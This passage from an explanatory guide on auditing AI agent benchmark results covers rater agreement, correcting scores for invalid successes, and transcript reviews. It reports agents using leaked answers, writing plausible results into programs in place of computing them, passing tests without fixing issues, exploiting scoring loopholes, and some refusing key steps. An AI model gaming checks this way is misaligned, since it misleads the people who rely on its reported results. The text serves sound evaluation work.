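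Two people should read each transcript independently, and the team should report how often they agree. Suppose each reader marks 8 of the 40 one-sided wins as invalid, and they give the same verdict on 36 of the 40. That is 90% agreement, but two readers who marked 8 wins at random would already agree on 68%. *Cohen's kappa* gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the readers achieved:

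κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A third reader, also blind to the arm, can decide the four disputed cases.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tested whether GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash remember the published fixes for issues in SWE-bench Verified. They compared responses to issues from the benchmark with responses to similar issues from the same repositories that were not in it. To check an automatic scorer, two authors labelled responses without knowing which group they came from, and reached a kappa of 0.79 for DeepSeek and 1.00 for GPT-4.1. However, the two could see which responses the scorer had flagged, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased their labels towards the scorer's.

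Agreement can be much lower on other questions. In the same paper, two authors assessed whether nine benchmark setups were open to leaks, and agreed on 90 of 117 judgments. They initially agreed on only four of the nine setups when judging whether and how a leak had occurred. The team should therefore measure agreement on the judgment that changes the score, which here is whether a success is valid.

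### Correcting the gain

Suppose the readers find that 7 of the 26 treatment-only wins and 1 of the 14 baseline-only wins are invalid. If the team counts these runs as unsolved, 19 treatment-only wins and 13 baseline-only wins remain. The gain falls from 6 points to (19 − 13)/200, or 3 points. The p-value from McNemar's exact test rises from 0.08 to 0.38, and the paired interval runs from −2.5 to 8.5 points.

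This correction is still incomplete, because the readers have checked only wins by one arm. Among the 86 pairs that both arms solved, the treatment run may also have an invalid success. If so, the pair becomes a win for the baseline. The full correction is

corrected gain = measured gain − (*F*₁ − *F*₀)/*N* + (*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*N*,

where *F* is the number of invalid successes in an arm, *M* is the number of correct solutions that the scoring rejected, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for treatment and baseline. The first adjustment requires reading the pairs both arms solved. The second requires reading failed runs, including the failed half of each discordant pair.

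Six more invalid successes in the treatment arm, with none in the baseline, would reduce the gain from 3 points to zero. Reading a sample of the pairs may not show whether there are that many. Suppose the readers check 30 of the 86 pairs and find two where only the treatment's success is invalid, and none where only the baseline's is. The treatment arm could then have anywhere from 2 to 16 such successes across all 86 pairs. Even if the baseline has none, the corrected gain could be anywhere from 2 points to −5, before allowing for run-to-run noise. If the decision depends on this, the team should read all 86 pairs.

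The readers must apply the same definition of an invalid success to both arms. Suppose they reject every treatment win where the agent opened a web page about the issue, which leaves 19 wins, but reject a baseline win only if the agent copied code from the page, which removes 1 of 14. The corrected gain is then (19 − 13)/200, or 3 points. If the stricter definition would have removed 5 baseline wins, applying it to both arms gives a gain of (19 − 9)/200, or 5 points. A team that mixes definitions can therefore change the result by choosing which one to apply to each arm.

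A team can remove the pair instead of counting invalid runs as unsolved. Yang and colleagues did this in a test where a model had to name the file that needs fixing. The issue text contained the file's name or path in 63 of 199 benchmark issues and 57 of 199 comparison issues. They removed a pair if either issue contained it, which eliminated 98 of the 199 pairs. Removing only the benchmark issues that contained the answer would have left the comparison arm with easier questions. But the remaining benchmark issues averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, so the result applies mainly to short issues.

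For the memory tool, neither method is entirely fair. An agent that copied an answer might have solved the task without it, so counting the run as unsolved may be too harsh. Removing the pair avoids that guess but changes which tasks the result covers. The best remedy is to block the source of the answer and rerun the affected tasks in both arms and all rounds. Rerunning only the invalid wins would bias the result, because those runs would be selected by their score.

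### What log reviews have found

Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 agent runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a standard evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost about $40,000. They then used language models to search about a tenth of the logs (2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks) for certain kinds of behaviour.

On AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by browsing the web, the reviewers found eight cases where an agent came across the correct answer in a published copy of the dataset or in a paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs instead of computing them. In roughly 40% of failed runs on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which counts the same as any other failure under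 pass-or-fail scoring.

The most serious fault was in a scaffold from TAU-bench's official repository. The agent's prompt contains worked examples, and reviewing the logs showed that these came from the test set. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and discarded all of them. The scores alone would not have revealed the fault. In a paired comparison of prompts with and without worked examples, the leak would have affected only the arm with examples and looked like a benefit of giving them.

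CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed the transcripts of its own evaluations in 2025. It built a search tool based on a language model, and people checked every successful case the tool reported. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, GPT-5 succeeded three times and o3 once by using answers published online. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved two after reading a later version of the software, and o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the issue. On a third benchmark, which had 15 tasks, several models met the scoring condition in a way its designers had not intended.

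Successful cases were rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. A failed attempt needs no correction because it added nothing to the score, but it is a sign that a more capable model might succeed. Even the rare successes could matter in a close comparison. Five invalid passes among 498 tasks raised o4-mini's score by 1 point, and CAISI found none of this kind for the four other models it ran on the same tasks, so a comparison between o4-mini and any of those models would be off by about a point.

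On the 15-task benchmark, several models used loopholes in the same few tasks. Repairing those tasks is more effective than judging each run separately, and it treats both arms alike. CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed cases, so its counts are lower bounds. Reading transcripts can also reveal simpler faults, such as the problems CAISI mentions with tools, tasks and the connection to the model.

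Missing logs should not count as evidence that nothing went wrong. When Yang and colleagues audited the nine HAL setups, they assessed three ways a leak could happen in each and recorded "unknown" where the evidence was missing. They could not rule out any of the 27 possibilities, and they confirmed leaks in four setups, all through the prompts, examples or scoring software.

### How much found answers inflate a score

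Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents that search the web find the answers to test questions. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and distinguished three kinds of leak:

| Leak | What the agent's search returns |
|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Links to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions |
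| Question context | A page with the question's text or its source, but no answer |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer |

Explicit answers had by far the clearest effect. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions. It got 95% of these right, and 85% of the rest. Leaving them out would lower its score from about 87% to 85%. The two groups contain different questions, so part of the gap could come from difficulty. But the agent's tentative answers on this benchmark were right 19% of the time just before it found an answer and 79% just after. (Wang and colleagues count a missing tentative answer as wrong, which makes the first figure too low.)

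The headline result is a score inflation of up to 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It seems to come from comparing the agent's overall score of 24.8% with its 20.8% on questions where no benchmark-related link appeared, which assumes that the questions are equally difficult. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so explicit answers can't have added more than about 2 points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without benchmark-related links than it did overall, so the same comparison would give a negative inflation. The 4% is therefore weak evidence of inflation, and the figures for explicit answers are more convincing.

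Frequent exposure to answers can also have little effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It answered 99 correctly with web search and 97 without it, so the answers it found could hardly have raised its score. Subtracting the number of exposed questions from the score would greatly underestimate how well the agent does without those answers.

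In a paired comparison, found answers favor whichever arm benefits from them more. A tool that makes the agent search more often could easily create such an imbalance. If both arms find the same answers, neither is favored, but the affected tasks can no longer show any benefit from the treatment, so the measured gain will be too small.

### Language models as readers

A person can read perhaps a few hundred transcripts, but a language model can read all 2,000 from model A. Software such as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* searches transcripts with fixed patterns or a language model, and lets the user check the results against human-labelled examples. It can split transcripts that are too long for the model, but a piece may then show the agent using an answer without showing where it found it.

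The main uncertainty is how accurate the automatic reader is. Published checks against human labels vary widely, and several measure only half of the problem:

| Automatic reader | What it looks for | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-5 | Broken instructions, AssistantBench | 13% of 49 flags | Not measured |
| Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-5 | Agent checks its own work, CORE-Bench | 0 of 31 flags | Not measured |
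| Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-5 | Broken instructions, TAU-bench | 6% of 36 flags | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Explicit answers, Medbullets | None | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Explicit answers, MedQA | 5% | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues, exact text match | Remembered fixes | 2 of 3 flags | 4 of 5 cases |

None of the three checks by Kapoor and colleagues covers shortcuts, the behaviour that matters most for correcting a score. They measured only false alarms because a person can verify a flag quickly, but to find misses, someone has to read long transcripts that the model did not flag. They also report agreement between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (kappa = 0.82), but two models can agree because they overlook the same things.

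The 17% miss rate in the Medbullets check is based on very few cases. The figures are consistent with ten answers detected and two missed, in which case the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

Yang and colleagues tested a scorer that searched for exact copies of lines from the published fix, without using a language model. It produced no false positives when they compared responses with fixes for other issues. When they compared responses with the fixes for the same issues, it flagged 3 of 168, but the human readers rejected two of these and found four remembered fixes that it had missed. The test with the wrong fixes was evidently too easy, like a positive control that is much larger than the effect under study. Yang and colleagues had decided to count the scorer's results only if it passed validation, so they left their question about remembered fixes open.

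Their sampling plan is a good example of how to find misses. For each language model, they read every flagged response, every near match, the 15 remaining responses with the most overlap, and 20 random ones from the rest. Each random response from GPT-4.1 represented 3.2 responses, including itself. With this weighting, GPT-4.1 had an estimated five or so remembered fixes among 84 responses, compared with one correct flag. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only three human-confirmed cases, but they could not have made it without the random responses.

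Once the team has measured both error rates, it can correct the count:

actual faults ≈ flags × (share of flags that are correct) / (share of faults that the reader flags)

If the reader flags 40 runs, 90% of its flags are correct, and it detects 80% of faults, there are about 45 faults. The team has to measure these rates separately for each arm because the memory tool's notes often contain code, and a language model may mistake an ordinary lookup for a found answer. If this happens in 20 of the 1,000 treatment runs that ended in success or failure, and all 20 were successes, counting flagged runs as unsolved would wrongly lower the gain by 2 percentage points.

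The human labels for this check must come from runs that the team did not use to write the reader's instructions. Otherwise the check measures how well the instructions fit those examples. If the language model or its instructions change, the team has to repeat the check.

### Explanations made up afterwards

One objection to reading transcripts is that a reader can find a story for any result. For example, they could credit a win for the tool to a good note the agent wrote, or blame a loss on the note distracting the agent. This could happen with HAL's results on SciCode, where agents program scientific algorithms. At least one tool call failed in 98% of the unsuccessful runs and in every successful run, so tool failures can't explain the difference. Someone who read only the unsuccessful runs would probably blame the tools.

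Reading pairs where both arms succeed or both fail protects against this mistake. The team should write down its questions before anyone opens a transcript, and word them so that two readers can answer them the same way. "Did memory help?" is too vague. A much better question is "Did the agent look up a note, and did its next edit use information from that note?", which readers can also ask of failed runs.

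Dubois and colleagues' agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, and on a first reading, some seemed to be refusing to take key steps. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases but missed refusals worded differently. The team needed a more precise definition of refusal and a more capable search before it could say how common refusals were. They warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence and recommend following it with a systematic analysis across transcripts.

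For the memory tool, suppose that readers of round 3 come to believe that notes help when the agent works on a task for a long time. They can split the 200 tasks into halves by the length of the baseline transcripts in round 3, then predict that the gain in the other four rounds will be larger for the long half. They have to record this prediction before anyone reads those rounds. If the whole 4-point gain comes from the long half, the gain should be about 8 points in that half and 0 in the other. The difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the test has a 63% chance of detecting it.

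If the prediction fails, the readers should drop the explanation or present it as a guess. If the prediction is correct, it supports the explanation, though only for these 200 tasks.
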